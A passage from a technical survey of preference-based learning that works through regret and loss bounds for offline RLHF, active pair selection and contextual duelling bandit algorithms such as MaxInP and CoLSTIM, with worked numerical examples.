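and β now stands for their radius. L(π) is the lowest value of π relative to v that is compatible with the data. If the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, the true relative value of any policy lies between L(π) and L(π) + 2w(π). For the best policy π* and the pessimistic choice π̂, which has the highest L, the loss is therefore at most

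L(π*) + 2w(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ 2w(π*).

The chosen policy has dropped out. It no longer matters how poorly the data cover bad options, as long as they cover the best one relative to v. In terms of n, the bound is

2cκ √((d + log(1/δ))/n) · ‖x̄(π*) − v‖ in the norm of (V/n)⁻¹.

The last factor, the coverage term, stays bounded when the comparisons that link the best policy to v remain a fixed share of the dataset as it grows. If V is not invertible, Zhu and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity to it, which introduces an extra term.

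The reference vector v is needed because comparisons determine only differences. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information about the second weight but not the first. With v = 0 the coverage term is infinite, even though the data are good enough for choosing between the two. With v = (1, 0) the term is at most 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data. An option with features v has no penalty, so whenever such an option is available, the pessimistic policy is, with high probability, at least as good as choosing it.

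A pessimistic learner passes over an excellent option that judges rarely saw, but no method can reliably identify such an option from the same data. The guarantee still holds if we replace π* with any other policy that the data cover well.

### Four options on which the greedy policy keeps losing

Zhu and colleagues construct a small problem in which more data does not help the greedy rule. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

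| Option | Features | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. The n − 1 comparisons have difference vector (0, 1, 0) and give a precise estimate of the second weight. Only the remaining comparison gives information about the first weight, and the inferior a₂ wins it about 27% of the time. When that happens, the likelihood is higher for a positive first weight, so the greedy rule picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. The expected loss levels off at about 0.27 as n grows.

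By the theorem, the loss is at least 0.1 for every n > 1. The written proof covers only n > 500, but the claim also holds for smaller samples. After an upset by a₂, the first estimated weight can be zero or negative only if a₁ also wins more than 80% of its comparisons with a₂, which has at most a 53% chance of happening.

The ε-accuracy lemma explains the failure. The difference between a₄ and a₁ is (−1, 0, 0), and V has the entry 1 in that direction however large n is, so the width never shrinks. With a₃ as the reference, the pessimistic rule penalises a₁ and a₂ by the same large width and avoids both. It stays with a₃, at a loss of 0.1, until the data show that a₄ is better. The coverage term for a₄ is close to 1, so the bound falls as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions each. As n grew, the estimation error in the norm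 of V/n shrank and the pessimistic policy improved, but the greedy policy did not.

The example depends on holding one direction at a single comparison while the rest of the dataset grows. If every direction kept a fixed share of the data, V would grow in proportion to n and the greedy rule would also improve as 1/√n. The question for a real dataset is therefore whether the policy can reach options unlike those the judges compared. A language model in training can, since it generates new responses. Zhu and colleagues connect their result to reward over-optimisation, in which the true quality of the responses first rises and then falls as training pushes the learned reward higher. They also read the usual penalty for moving away from the original model as an approximate form of pessimism.

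Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can beat the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For d > 6 and n large enough, every method has a loss of at least cΛ√(d/n) on some problem whose coverage term is at most Λ. Their construction gives each prompt three options. Most comparisons are between the second and third, and only a fraction 2/Λ² are between the first and third. The best option is either the first or the second, and the gap is too small for the few comparisons between the first and third to show which. The lower bound matches the upper bound in n, d and Λ. The utilities in the construction are small, so it does not show that the factor κ is necessary.

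### Rankings of several options

Judges often rank K responses at once. Zhu and colleagues model this with the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge chooses each option as the best with probability proportional to e^u, then chooses from the rest in the same way until all are ranked. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the running example, the judge chooses B first with probability 0.485 and then A over C with probability 0.802, so the correct ranking B, A, C has probability of about 39%.

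One way to estimate the weights is to maximise the likelihood of the full rankings. Another is to split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit those as separate comparisons, as OpenAI did for its 2022 language model InstructGPT. The pairs are not independent, which was the previous section's objection to such data, but each pair on its own still follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the split estimate converges to the right weights. Zhu and colleagues' bound for the split estimator is the pairwise bound with n as the number of rankings, not pairs, so a thousand rankings of ten responses count as 1,000 observations rather than 45,000.

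They prove a bound for the full-ranking estimator that is worse by a factor of K², which they attribute to a loose proof. This estimator nevertheless has the smaller variance in large samples, because it is the true maximum likelihood estimator. It also had the smaller error in their simulations, which used random three-dimensional features and up to 500 rankings, and its advantage was larger for K = 9 than for K = 4. Fitting whole rankings is therefore the better choice for someone who trusts the Plackett–Luce model. The split estimator needs only the weaker assumption that each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model.

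### General reward functions and whole trajectories

The reward models used in practice are neural networks, which don't fit the linear theory. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound contains a curvature term that doesn't shrink as the amount of data grows. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remove that term by changing the confidence set. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, starts from a class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one. It keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of the best, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value over those candidates. As before, it measures value relative to a reference, here a distribution over outcomes.

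With N comparisons, the loss relative to a target policy is at most

c · C · κ √(log(𝒩/δ)/N).

Here 𝒩 is the number of small brackets of functions needed to cover the class, and for linear rewards log 𝒩 is of order d up to logarithms. The coefficient C generalises the coverage term. It is the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards in the class, of the error on the difference between target and reference to the root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. If C is small, no candidate can fit the data well and still have a large error on that difference. For linear rewards and an empirical version of C, Zhan and colleagues recover the earlier result up to logarithms. When target and reference coincide, C is zero, so using one side of the data as the reference guarantees a policy at least as good as the one that produced that side.

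Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case search is computationally hard in general, and they suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty.

The result also covers trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, such as a robot's complete attempt at a task. Here comparisons give less information than step-by-step rewards would. Suppose judges always compare a soup that is salted and cooked for an hour with one that is unsalted and cooked for ten minutes. Each choice appears in half of the soups, so the data cover every step well. But the judges' answers depend only on the combined effect of salt and time. However many answers there are, they would not show whether a salted soup should cook for ten minutes.

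Zhan and colleagues prove a general version. Even when the true reward is a sum over steps, some problems have good coverage at every step and yet leave every method with a constant loss, however much data there is. The data must cover the target policy's whole trajectories, which can be a far stronger requirement. If each step is half as likely in the data as under the target policy, a 20-step trajectory can be about a million times rarer in the data. Restricting the reward class weakens this requirement, because C depends only on errors that functions in the class can make.

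Judges can also compare single actions within a longer task by how well the task could go after each action. Pessimism is difficult to apply here because the judges' answers concern value under optimal play, while a lower bound would need the value under each candidate policy. Zhan and colleagues use the greedy rule instead. They assume that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare, and that one of the two actions in each comparison ranges over all the alternatives.

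### When utility gaps stay away from zero

A policy that always picks the best option has zero loss even if its utility estimates are slightly off. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, use this to prove a much faster rate. Their algorithm, RL-LOW, clips observed win rates to the range allowed by the known bound on utilities, then takes their log-odds to estimate utility differences. It estimates the difference between any two options as a weighted combination of the estimates for pairs that judges compared. Among all valid weights w, it uses those that minimise Σ w²/N, where N is each compared pair's share of the data. The minimised sum, γ, is proportional to a bound on the variance of the estimate. RL-LOW then picks the option estimated to be better than all others, without applying pessimism.

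For sufficiently large n, the expected loss is at most exp(−n/(cH)). The hardness H is the largest γ/Δ² among the suboptimal options, where Δ is the gap in utility between an option and the best one, and the constant c depends on the bound on utilities. Chen and Tan also prove a lower bound of the same form. For each problem in a broad family, there is a second problem of similar hardness, and no method's expected loss can shrink at a faster exponential rate on both, apart from constants. They show that if the compared differences don't span the difference between two options, as when a judge compares only A with C, no method can bring the loss to zero on every problem compatible with the data.

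The exponential rate is consistent with the lower bound of order 1/√n because the exponential bound applies to a fixed problem as n grows, while the lower bound applies to the hardest problem for each n, whose gap shrinks as n grows. The following table shows both cases for the choice between A and B, when the data again consist of equal numbers of comparisons along (1, 0) and (0, 1). The figures are large-sample approximations that hold the standard error fixed as the gap varies.

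| n | Expected loss, gap 0.16 | Hardest gap for this n | Expected loss at that gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0.027 | 0.126 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.0046 | 0.063 | 0.014 |
| 4,000 | 0.00001 | 0.032 | 0.007 |

With a fixed gap, the loss nearly vanishes once the standard error is well below the gap. At the hardest gap, the loss only halves each time n quadruples. This gap is the hardest because a larger one would be easier to detect, and a mistake about a smaller one would cause less loss. RL-LOW satisfies both kinds of bound, since Chen and Tan also prove a worst-case rate of 1/√n for it.

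The four-option example does not contradict the exponential rate either. Chen and Tan assume that each pair's share of the data stays constant as n grows, but here the comparison between a₂ and a₃ has a share of only 1/n. So γ for a₁ is n, H is at least n, and n/H never exceeds 1, which means the exponential bound does not approach zero as n grows.

The exponential rate explains why greedy choices often succeed long before a confidence bound can certify them. The learner can't use this rate to decide when to stop, because H depends on the unknown gaps.

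### Choosing which pairs to label

Sometimes the prompts and responses are fixed, but the learner can choose which pairs the judges label. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, show that the usual practice of sampling prompts at random can fail. Their example has N prompts with two responses each and a budget of T labels, far fewer than N. The difference vector is (1, 0) for all prompts but one, and (−½, √3/2) for the remaining prompt. The true weights make the first response better by log(N − 1) for every prompt, so judges almost never err. With probability at least 1 − 2T/N, the learner never samples the remaining prompt and sees the first response win every time. It then puts all the weight on the first feature and picks the wrong response to the prompt it never sampled.

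With N = 10,000 and T = 100, the failure has probability at least 98% and reduces utility by 9.2 units. This is the loss on the worst prompt, which is what Das and colleagues measure. Zhu and colleagues average the loss over prompts, and by their definition it is below 0.001. Random sampling is therefore a problem mainly when rare prompts matter, such as questions about medical emergencies in a general chatbot.

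Their algorithm, Active Preference Optimization (APO), queries the pair with the largest ‖z‖_{H⁻¹} over all prompts and all pairs of responses, where H is the slope-weighted design matrix from the previous section. After T labels, APO averages its estimates and acts greedily. In the problem above, the odd prompt would be the least tested after one query along (1, 0), so APO would query it next.

A simplified argument with V in place of H shows why the greedy rule is safe here. Each query adds the widest remaining pair to V, and widths can only shrink, so the widest pair at the end is no wider than the queried pairs were on average. Li and colleagues show that the sum of ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} over T rounds is at most of order √(dT log T). Dividing by T gives every pair a width of at most order β√(d log T/T), and the greedy rule is then safe by the ε-accuracy lemma. Choosing queries actively therefore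 ensures that the data have the coverage that must be assumed when using pessimism.

Das and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt falls as 1/√T with a factor √κ, where earlier work had κ. The improvement comes from the slope weights in H. The bound can still be weak because κ is at least about N in their example, so √(κ/T) is large whenever T is far below N. They also used a batch version of APO to train GPT-2 on film-review sentiment and the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B on human preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness. They report better results than uniform sampling in both cases. Both models are small, and the theory assumes fixed features, so the experiments support the selection rule more than the bound.

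APO's rule does not account for how likely each answer to a candidate pair is. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) queries pairs whose estimated utilities are nearly equal, and claims the first instance-dependent bound on the number of labels for this problem. The link is steepest at a tie, so among pairs with difference vectors of equal length, an evenly matched pair gives the most informative answer. Whether to prioritise near-ties also depends on the aim. Ranking responses correctly requires resolving them, but some can be left unresolved if the aim is low utility loss, because picking A over B loses only 0.16 in utility, while picking C loses 1.56.

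## Choosing the most uncertain pair: Saha's algorithms

A learner that only gathers data for a later choice can compare any pair, so Active Preference Optimization always queries the pair with the largest width. In a duelling bandit, each comparison also adds to the regret. The learner therefore needs pairs that are informative but contain no bad options.

### Why a GLM bandit algorithm settles on best against worst

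A GLM bandit algorithm applied directly to difference vectors favours the wrong pairs. UCB-GLM, from Li and colleagues, picks the vector x with the highest value of xᵀθ̂ + α‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, which is the estimated score plus a bonus for uncertainty. If its options are all the difference vectors and a win for the first option counts as a reward of 1, the expected reward is the probability that the first option wins. This probability is highest when the best option meets the worst. With the doubled range and a suitable opening phase, the UCB-GLM theorem still holds and gives regret of order d√T, but that regret is measured against the pair of best and worst options.

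In the running example, UCB-GLM converges on B against C, where B's win rate is 0.826. The ideal duel, B against B, has a win rate of 0.5, so UCB-GLM would count it as a loss of 0.326 a round. A search engine that worked this way would keep mixing its worst ranking into the results page because its best ranking beats that one most often. The average regret is 0.78 a round, or 78,000 over 100,000 rounds. Saha concludes that any GLM bandit algorithm applied directly to duels has regret proportional to T.

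Aiming for evenly matched pairs instead would not help, because A against A and C against C both have win rates of 0.5. The outcome of a duel depends on u(x) − u(y), while average regret depends on u(x) + u(y). A rule based only on a pair's win probability therefore can't distinguish the ideal duel from the worst one. The learner has to use the estimated weights to work out which options are good.

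The failure is specific to average regret. Under weak regret, a duel between B and C costs nothing. If the learner plays x against y, the utility difference falls short of the best-against-worst difference by

(u_max − u(x)) + (u(y) − u_min).

Neither part is negative, so this shortfall is at least as large as the weak regret. The proof for UCB-GLM bounds the sum of the shortfalls by order d√T, so the same bound holds for weak regret. The algorithm is thus usable when people take the better option and ignore the other, though it would still show them many poor options. (A later section covers reductions that use reward-based algorithms in a different way and do control average regret.)

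### Maximum-Informative-Pair

Saha's simpler algorithm, Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP), works as follows:

1. Play random pairs for t₀ rounds, with t₀ large enough that the smallest eigenvalue of V reaches 1 with high probability.
2. In each later round, estimate θ̂ from all the comparisons so far.
3. Keep every option that might still be the best. Option x stays if (x − y)ᵀθ̂ + β‖x − y‖_{V⁻¹} ≥ 0 for every other option y on offer.
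4. Play the two kept options with the largest ‖x − y‖_{V⁻¹}. If only one option is left, play it against itself.
5. Observe the winner and add zzᵀ to V.

The learner removes an option from the kept set only if some rival's estimated lead over it exceeds the confidence width for that pair. It recomputes the set every round because the available options may change.

The table below shows the algorithm on the running example with T = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, which makes β about 37. It leaves out the opening phase and treats the estimates as equal to the true weights.

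| Rounds | Kept options | Duels | Average regret per round | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1,130 | A, B, C | All three pairs equally often | 0.573 | 650 |
| 1,131 to 54,400 | A, B | A against B | 0.08 | 4,260 |
| 54,401 to 100,000 | B | B against B | 0 | 0 |

While all three options remain, playing the widest pair keeps the widths roughly equal, at about β√(2/n) after n rounds. C drops out when the widths fall below 1.56, the distance between B and C. The learner then needs more than 50,000 duels to separate A from B, but each duel adds little regret. Total regret is about 4,900, compared with 78,000 for best against worst.

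Without the kept set, the learner would keep playing the three pairs equally often and lose 0.573 in every round. If it used the kept set but did not choose the widest pair from it, it could get stuck playing A against A while A is still in the set.

### The regret bound, step by step

As in the section on estimation, options have length at most 1 and weights have length at most S. Let V be the design matrix before the current round, and let β be the confidence radius from that section with t = T. If the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least 1 after the opening phase, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

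|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ β‖z‖_{V⁻¹}

for every direction z and every later round. The rest of the proof assumes that this holds.

**The best option stays in the kept set.** Let x* be the best option on offer and y any other. The true difference (x* − y)ᵀθ* is at least zero, and the estimate is within the confidence width of it. Therefore

(x* − y)ᵀθ̂ ≥ −β‖x* − y‖_{V⁻¹},

which is the condition for staying.

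**Each played option loses at most twice its width from the best.** Let x be one of the two options in the duel. Since x is in the kept set, the estimated lead of x* over it is at most β‖x* − x‖_{V⁻¹}. The true lead can exceed the estimated lead by at most the same amount, so

u(x*) − u(x) ≤ 2β‖x* − x‖_{V⁻¹}.

**The learner plays the widest pair in the kept set**, and z is that pair's difference vector. Both x* and x are in the set, so ‖x* − x‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ ‖z‖_{V⁻¹}. The same holds for the other option in the duel. The average regret of the round is therefore at most 2β‖z‖_{V⁻¹}. This bounds the regret, which the learner can't observe, by a quantity that shrinks with each duel.

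**The widths have a small sum.** Write w for ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} in a given round. Adding zzᵀ to V multiplies its determinant by 1 + w². Over all the rounds after the opening phase, the sum of log(1 + w²) is therefore the logarithm of the final determinant minus that of the determinant at the start. The starting determinant is at least 1. Each difference vector has length at most 2, so the final eigenvalues add up to at most 4T, and their product is at most (4T/d)^d. Hence

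Σ log(1 + w²) ≤ d log(4T/d).

Since z has length at most 2 and the eigenvalues of V are at least 1, w² is at most 4. Over that range w² is at most 2.49 log(1 + w²), with the ratio largest at w² = 4. So Σ w² ≤ 2.49 d log(4T/d), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

Σ w ≤ √(2.49 dT log(4T/d)).

**Putting the parts together.** Each opening round loses at most 2S. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, where the second δ covers the chance that the random opening pairs leave a direction poorly tested,

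average regret ≤ 2St₀ + 2β√(2.49 dT log(4T/d)).

Because β grows like κ√(d log T), the bound is of order κd√T log T. Quadrupling the number of rounds slightly more than doubles the bound, so the regret per round tends to zero.

The main term in Saha's theorem is about 2.2 times smaller, but the rate is the same. Most of the difference comes from the smaller confidence radius questioned earlier. Saha also replaces 2.49 with 2, which Li and colleagues proved for vectors of length at most 1. The 2 is valid for differences too if the opening phase continues until the smallest eigenvalue of V is 4, since w is then at most 1. Saha bounds the regret of each opening round by 1 rather than 2S, because the paper assumes utilities between 0 and 1.

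The bound is very loose for small problems. In the running example with T = 100,000, the main term comes to about 183,000, while even playing C against itself in every round would lose only 156,000. The theorem is informative about how regret grows with T and d, but not about how much a learner with three options will lose. (A later section deals with the factor κ, which is responsible for much of the looseness.)

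Saha assumes that the options in every round are drawn independently from the same distribution. MaxInP needs this assumption only to ensure that the random pairs in its opening phase test every direction. Adding a multiple of the identity to V, as described earlier, makes the opening phase unnecessary, and the proof then covers options that change in any way, even in response to earlier answers.

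### Stages and independence

MaxInP has regret of order d√T, where one factor of √d comes from β and the other from the sum of the widths. The √d in β comes from using an ellipsoid that covers every direction at once, but only K(K − 1)/2 directions matter in a round with K options. The sharper bound of Li and colleagues for a single direction has no √d, and applying it to every pair in every round adds only a factor of order √log(TK). However, this bound requires the answers to be independent given the pairs.

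MaxInP's data violate that condition. If C appears often at first and then disappears, someone who sees the list of duels but not the results can infer that C lost many of its early duels. The choice of pairs thus carries information about the results, so the results are not independent given the pairs.

Saha's other algorithm, Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel, restores the independence by sorting rounds into about log₂T stages, each with its own records. The method goes back to work by Peter Auer on linear bandits in 2002, and Li and colleagues used it for GLM bandits. In every round, all the options on offer enter stage 1. In stage s, the learner estimates the weights from that stage's records alone, then computes a confidence width η‖x − y‖_{V⁻¹} for each remaining pair, with η = (3κ/2)√(2 log(3TK/δ)). What it does next depends on these widths:

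- If every width is at most 1/√T, the learner plays the option with the highest estimated utility. The opponent is the option with the highest sum of estimated utility and width relative to that first choice. The result goes into no stage's records.
- If every width is at most 2^(−s) but some exceed 1/√T, the learner drops each option whose estimated utility is more than 2^(−s) below another's. The remaining options move to stage s + 1.
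- If some pair has a width above 2^(−s), the learner plays such a pair and adds the result to the records of stage s.

Whether a duel enters the records of stage s depends on the widths in that stage and on which options survived the lower stages. The widths depend on the earlier difference vectors but not on which option won, and the set of surviving options depends on answers recorded in the lower stages. Answers in stage s affect only higher stages, so they are independent given the pairs in stage s, and the sharper bound applies.

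The regret bound follows from counting the duels in each stage's records. An option that reaches stage s has passed a test at accuracy 2^(−(s−1)), so its loss is at most 4 · 2^(−s). Every duel in the records of stage s has a width above 2^(−s), and by the determinant argument the widths of n_s such duels add up to at most order η√(dn_s log T). So n_s · 2^(−s) is at most of that order, and so is the stage's total regret. Summing over the stages with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives η√(dT) times logarithmic factors. The duels outside the records add at most 2/√T each to the regret, or 2√T in total. The total regret is therefore of order κ√(dT log K), up to factors of log T.

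This argument has a gap for the algorithm as published, which puts the random opening duels into the records of every stage. Their results help decide which options survive stage 1, and so which pairs stage 2 plays, but they also count as data in stage 2. A simple fix is to collect a separate random batch for each stage, which multiplies the length of the opening phase by about log₂T.

The assumption of randomly drawn options is harder to remove here than in MaxInP. If past answers could influence which options are offered, the pairs in a stage would again carry information about its answers. The sharper bound also needs V to be large in every direction, and regularisation can't replace real comparisons. As calculated earlier, making V large enough takes more than 260,000 comparisons in the running example, whereas MaxInP would have settled on B after about 54,000 rounds.

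The staged algorithm has an advantage only when there are many features. For T = 100,000, K = 50 and δ = 0.05, its radius η is smaller than β once d reaches about 17. Saha and Gopalan note that its bound improves on MaxInP's as long as K grows more slowly than 2^d.

### How small the regret can be

To show that the staged algorithm is nearly optimal, Saha turns any duelling learner into a learner for linear bandits, where the reward is xᵀθ* plus noise. When the duelling learner chooses to compare x and y, the linear bandit learner plays x in one round and y in the next, then returns the option with the higher reward as the winner. If the noise is independent across rounds and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, the duelling learner receives exactly the answers that a Bradley–Terry judge would give.

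The two linear bandit rounds together lose (u_max − u(x)) + (u_max − u(y)), which is twice the average regret of the duel. A duelling learner with regret R over T rounds therefore yields a linear bandit learner with regret 2R over 2T rounds. Chu and colleagues proved in 2011 that every linear bandit learner has regret of at least γ√(dT) on some problem with T rounds, for a constant γ and T ≥ d². It follows that

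R ≥ (γ/2)√(2dT).

Comparisons therefore can't give a better rate than numerical rewards. Saha takes the linear bandit bound as given, without checking that the problems used to prove it remain hard with Gumbel noise and with each set of options offered twice in a row. The conclusion doesn't depend on this step, because the paper also proves it directly for pairs, as described below.

Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, prove a lower bound that is larger by a factor of √d. They show that if the learner can choose from all vectors of length at most 1 in every round, some θ* leads to an expected average regret of at least d√T/(24√2) for large enough T.

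In their construction, each coordinate of θ* is ±Δ, with Δ of order √(d/T). The best option has entries ±1/√d with the same signs as θ*, so the learner has to determine d signs to find it. The squared entries of a difference vector add up to at most 4, so a duel that tests one coordinate strongly has to test the others weakly. After T rounds, the evidence about a typical coordinate is of order Δ²T/d, which is a constant, so a fixed share of the signs remains uncertain. Each wrong sign adds 2Δ/√d to the loss per round. With a fixed share of the signs wrong, the loss is of order Δ√d = d/√T per round, or d√T in total.

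This doesn't contradict the upper bound of order √(dT log K), since that bound contains K. In the construction, any of 2^d sign patterns could be the best option. Setting K = 2^d gives log K = d log 2, and √(dT log K) becomes 0.83 d√T. So the two lower bounds describe different problems:

| Options on offer | No learner can beat | MaxInP | Staged algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few | √(dT) | d√T | √(dT) |
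| About 2^d | d√T | d√T | d√T |

The table leaves out constants, κ and factors of log T. Saha calls MaxInP suboptimal by a factor of √d, which is accurate for a short list of options, but MaxInP's rate is the best possible when the options fill the whole ball. With 50 options and ten features, √(d log K) is 6.3 and d is 10, so the possible gain is small. With 100 features, they are 20 and 100. A website that uses 100 features to pick one of 50 articles is closer to the first row, while a system that can generate almost any response is closer to the second.

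MaxInP also requires a lot of computation when the set of options is very large. It compares all pairs of options to find the kept set and then the widest pair, which means 1,225 pairs for 50 options and about half a million for 1,000. Li, Zhao and Gu point out that the kept set is even harder to calculate when the set of options is infinite.

### Picking a winner from more than two options

A shopping site often shows a customer ten products at once and records which one the customer clicks. Saha models the click as the first choice in the Plackett–Luce model, with q options on display. Average regret now measures the gap between the best option's utility and the mean utility of the options shown. Saha proves that for every q, some problem forces a regret of at least √(dT)/(32√90). This rate is the same as for pairs and does not depend on q, even though a winner among ten might seem to reveal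 more than a winner among two.

In the hard problem, there are d options with no shared features, and one of them is better than the others by a small amount ε. The learner has to find out which. When it shows q options, the evidence that a single answer provides about any one of them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two possible distributions of answers, is approximately

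(ε²/2)(1/q)(1 − 1/q).

Summed over the q options on display, this is (ε²/2)(1 − 1/q). A pair therefore gives a total of ε²/4, and even an enormous set gives less than ε²/2. Showing more options spreads the evidence more thinly, and at best doubles the total. (The published proof gives every ordinary option a utility of ½, which makes θ* longer than the paper allows when d > 4. Subtracting ½ from all utilities solves this without changing any choice.)

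Li, Zhao and Gu cite this lower bound as d√T, but Saha's theorem has √(dT).

To get an upper bound, Saha extends the staged algorithm to sets of q options. The extended algorithm treats each answer as q − 1 comparisons, one between the winner and each other option shown. The proof then applies a theorem for independent samples, but these comparisons are not independent because they share a winner. A learner who can show just two options can avoid the problem by using the pairwise algorithm, which already has the optimal rate.

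The result applies to the worst case, and to answers that name only a winner. Saha expects that larger sets could still help when the best option is clearly better than the rest, but leaves that analysis open. A judge who ranked all ten products would also provide much more information than one who only picked a favourite.

### Simulations

Saha and Gopalan tested both algorithms on simulated judges with 10 features and 50 options, averaging the results over 50 runs. They varied the length of θ* to create three levels of difficulty. In the easy problems the length was of order 1/√d, so the options had similar utilities and choosing a worse one added little regret. In the hard problems it was of order √d, which spread the utilities widely. MaxInP and the staged algorithm had lower regret than three existing duelling methods at every level, and the difference was largest on the hard problems.

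Two of the three competitors, RUCB and a version of Self-Sparring, learn about each option separately and don't use features. Their poor results are better evidence for using a linear model than for Saha's rules for choosing pairs. The third, a form of Thompson sampling, fit a linear model and performed reasonably well.

In further tests with 1,500 rounds, the number of options had almost no effect on the regret of Saha's two algorithms. Regret rose with the number of features, and rose faster for MaxInP than for the staged algorithm, as the theory predicts. But these runs can't have used the theorem's settings, because with ten features the condition on V for the sharper bound requires more than 500,000 opening rounds, even if the link has its maximum slope everywhere. The simulations therefore support working in stages but don't test the theorem's guarantee.

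Saha and Gopalan also tested their algorithms on three nonlinear utility functions, replacing the linear model with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model. The algorithms still did best in almost all cases, although no regret bound covers this version.

Later simulations were less favourable to MaxInP. Li, Zhao and Gu compared it with their own algorithm, FGTS.CDB, which draws two plausible weight vectors at random and plays the best option under each. FGTS.CDB had much lower regret over 2,500 rounds with 32 options, whether there were 5, 10 or 15 features. The paper gives the number of runs as 10 in one place and 30 in another. For MaxInP, they used the best-performing confidence radius among 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, whereas the theoretical radius for ten features would be in the thousands. This tuning made the comparison fair to MaxInP as a practical method, but the version they ran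 has no proven regret bound.

One likely reason for MaxInP's higher regret is that it ignores estimated utilities once an option is in the kept set. In the running example, C takes part in two-thirds of the duels in the first 1,130 rounds, even though its estimated utility is by far the lowest.

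## A favourite and a challenger: CoLSTIM and its successors

Bengs and colleagues propose CoLSTIM, which uses the estimated utilities that MaxInP ignores to choose both options. The learner first picks a favourite and then the challenger with the best chance of beating it. CoLSTIM applies this rule as soon as the opening phase ends, while Saha's staged algorithm applies a similar rule only in rounds where every width is already tiny.

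### How CoLSTIM picks a pair

1. Play random pairs for the opening rounds, until V is large enough.
2. In each later round, estimate θ̂ from all the comparisons so far.
3. Draw a random perturbation ε for each option from the distribution of the judge's errors (Gumbel for the Bradley–Terry model). With probability p_t, draw separately for each option. Otherwise, use one draw for all of them. Clip large values.
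4. Make the option with the highest xᵀθ̂ + ε‖x‖_{V⁻¹} the favourite, f.
5. Make the option with the highest (g − f)ᵀθ̂ + β‖g − f‖_{V⁻¹} the challenger, g. This is the largest lead over the favourite that the data still allow. The favourite can be its own challenger, with a score of zero.
6. Observe the winner and add zzᵀ to V.

Steps 3 and 4 imitate a judge who perceives each utility with some error, which explains the "IM" (imitator) in the name.

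Suppose the perturbations are negligible, β is about 37 and the estimates equal the true weights, as in the earlier example for MaxInP. B is then always the favourite. In the first 1,130 rounds, its challenger is A about 930 times and C about 200 times, whereas MaxInP uses C in about 750 of those rounds. The average regret over these rounds is about 230, compared with 650 for MaxInP. The advantage then shrinks, because both algorithms need more than 50,000 duels between A and B to rule out A. Total regret is about 4,700, against 4,900 for MaxInP.

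The regret bound takes only a few lines. Write w for ‖f − g‖_{V⁻¹} and suppose that the favourite simply has the highest estimated utility. When the confidence bound holds, the favourite's loss is

u(x*) − u(f) ≤ (x* − f)ᵀθ̂ + β‖x* − f‖_{V⁻¹} ≤ (g − f)ᵀθ̂ + βw ≤ βw.

The middle step holds because g has the highest score of all challengers, including x*. The last step holds because no option has a higher estimate than f. The challenger's loss is the favourite's loss plus u(f) − u(g), and u(f) − u(g) is at most (f − g)ᵀθ̂ + βw. The two estimated differences cancel, so the challenger's loss is at most 2βw. The average regret of the round is therefore at most 1.5βw. The widths add up as they did for MaxInP, so total regret is of order κd√T log T.

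The perturbations only make this bound worse. A shared draw adds a small multiple of w. Separate draws can make a poor option the favourite, so the proof treats every round with separate draws as a complete loss and works only if p_t falls like 1/√t. For d = 2, κ = 9.5 and T = 100,000, the theorem's formula gives p_t = 1 in every round, which makes the guarantee trivial over that horizon. Bengs and colleagues note that the clipping threshold can be arbitrarily small, which makes the choice of favourite practically greedy. The challenger's bonus still makes the learner explore. If A is wrongly the favourite, the learner keeps choosing B as the challenger until the estimates change.

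### Linear stochastic transitivity

For CoLSTIM, Bengs and colleagues assume a linear stochastic transitivity model, in which x beats y with probability μ(u(x) − u(y)) for some symmetric, increasing link μ, which need not be logistic. Transitivity follows because utility differences add. If x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x beats z at least as often as y does. In the running example, A beats C with probability 0.802 and B beats C with probability 0.826.

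The link matters in only one step of the proof, where the noise in the answers becomes an error in θ̂. Everything after that involves utilities and widths alone. The learner must know the link, its slope must not change too abruptly, and the slope must stay above 1/κ over the reachable differences. How restrictive the last condition is depends on the judge's errors:

| Judge's errors | κ for differences up to 2 | κ for differences up to 6 |
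| --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel (Bradley–Terry) | 9.5 | 405 |
| Gaussian (probit) | 9.6 | 29,000 |
| Exponential with rate 1 | 15 | 810 |

The probit link causes no problem when utilities are close together, but it flattens much faster than the other links. The theorem still applies to it when utilities are widely spread, but with a far worse constant. Bengs and colleagues also state that all three links have the exponential-family form, but only the logistic link does. For the other two, the learner should use the quasi-likelihood estimator from the section on estimation.

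The opening phase needs a stronger assumption than the published one. Bengs and colleagues require the options in each round to span the feature space, but V is built from the differences between options. If the only options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they span the plane, but every duel between the two has the difference vector (1, −1) or its negative, so V never becomes invertible. Requiring the differences to span the space removes the problem.

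### Where the rate √(dT) comes from

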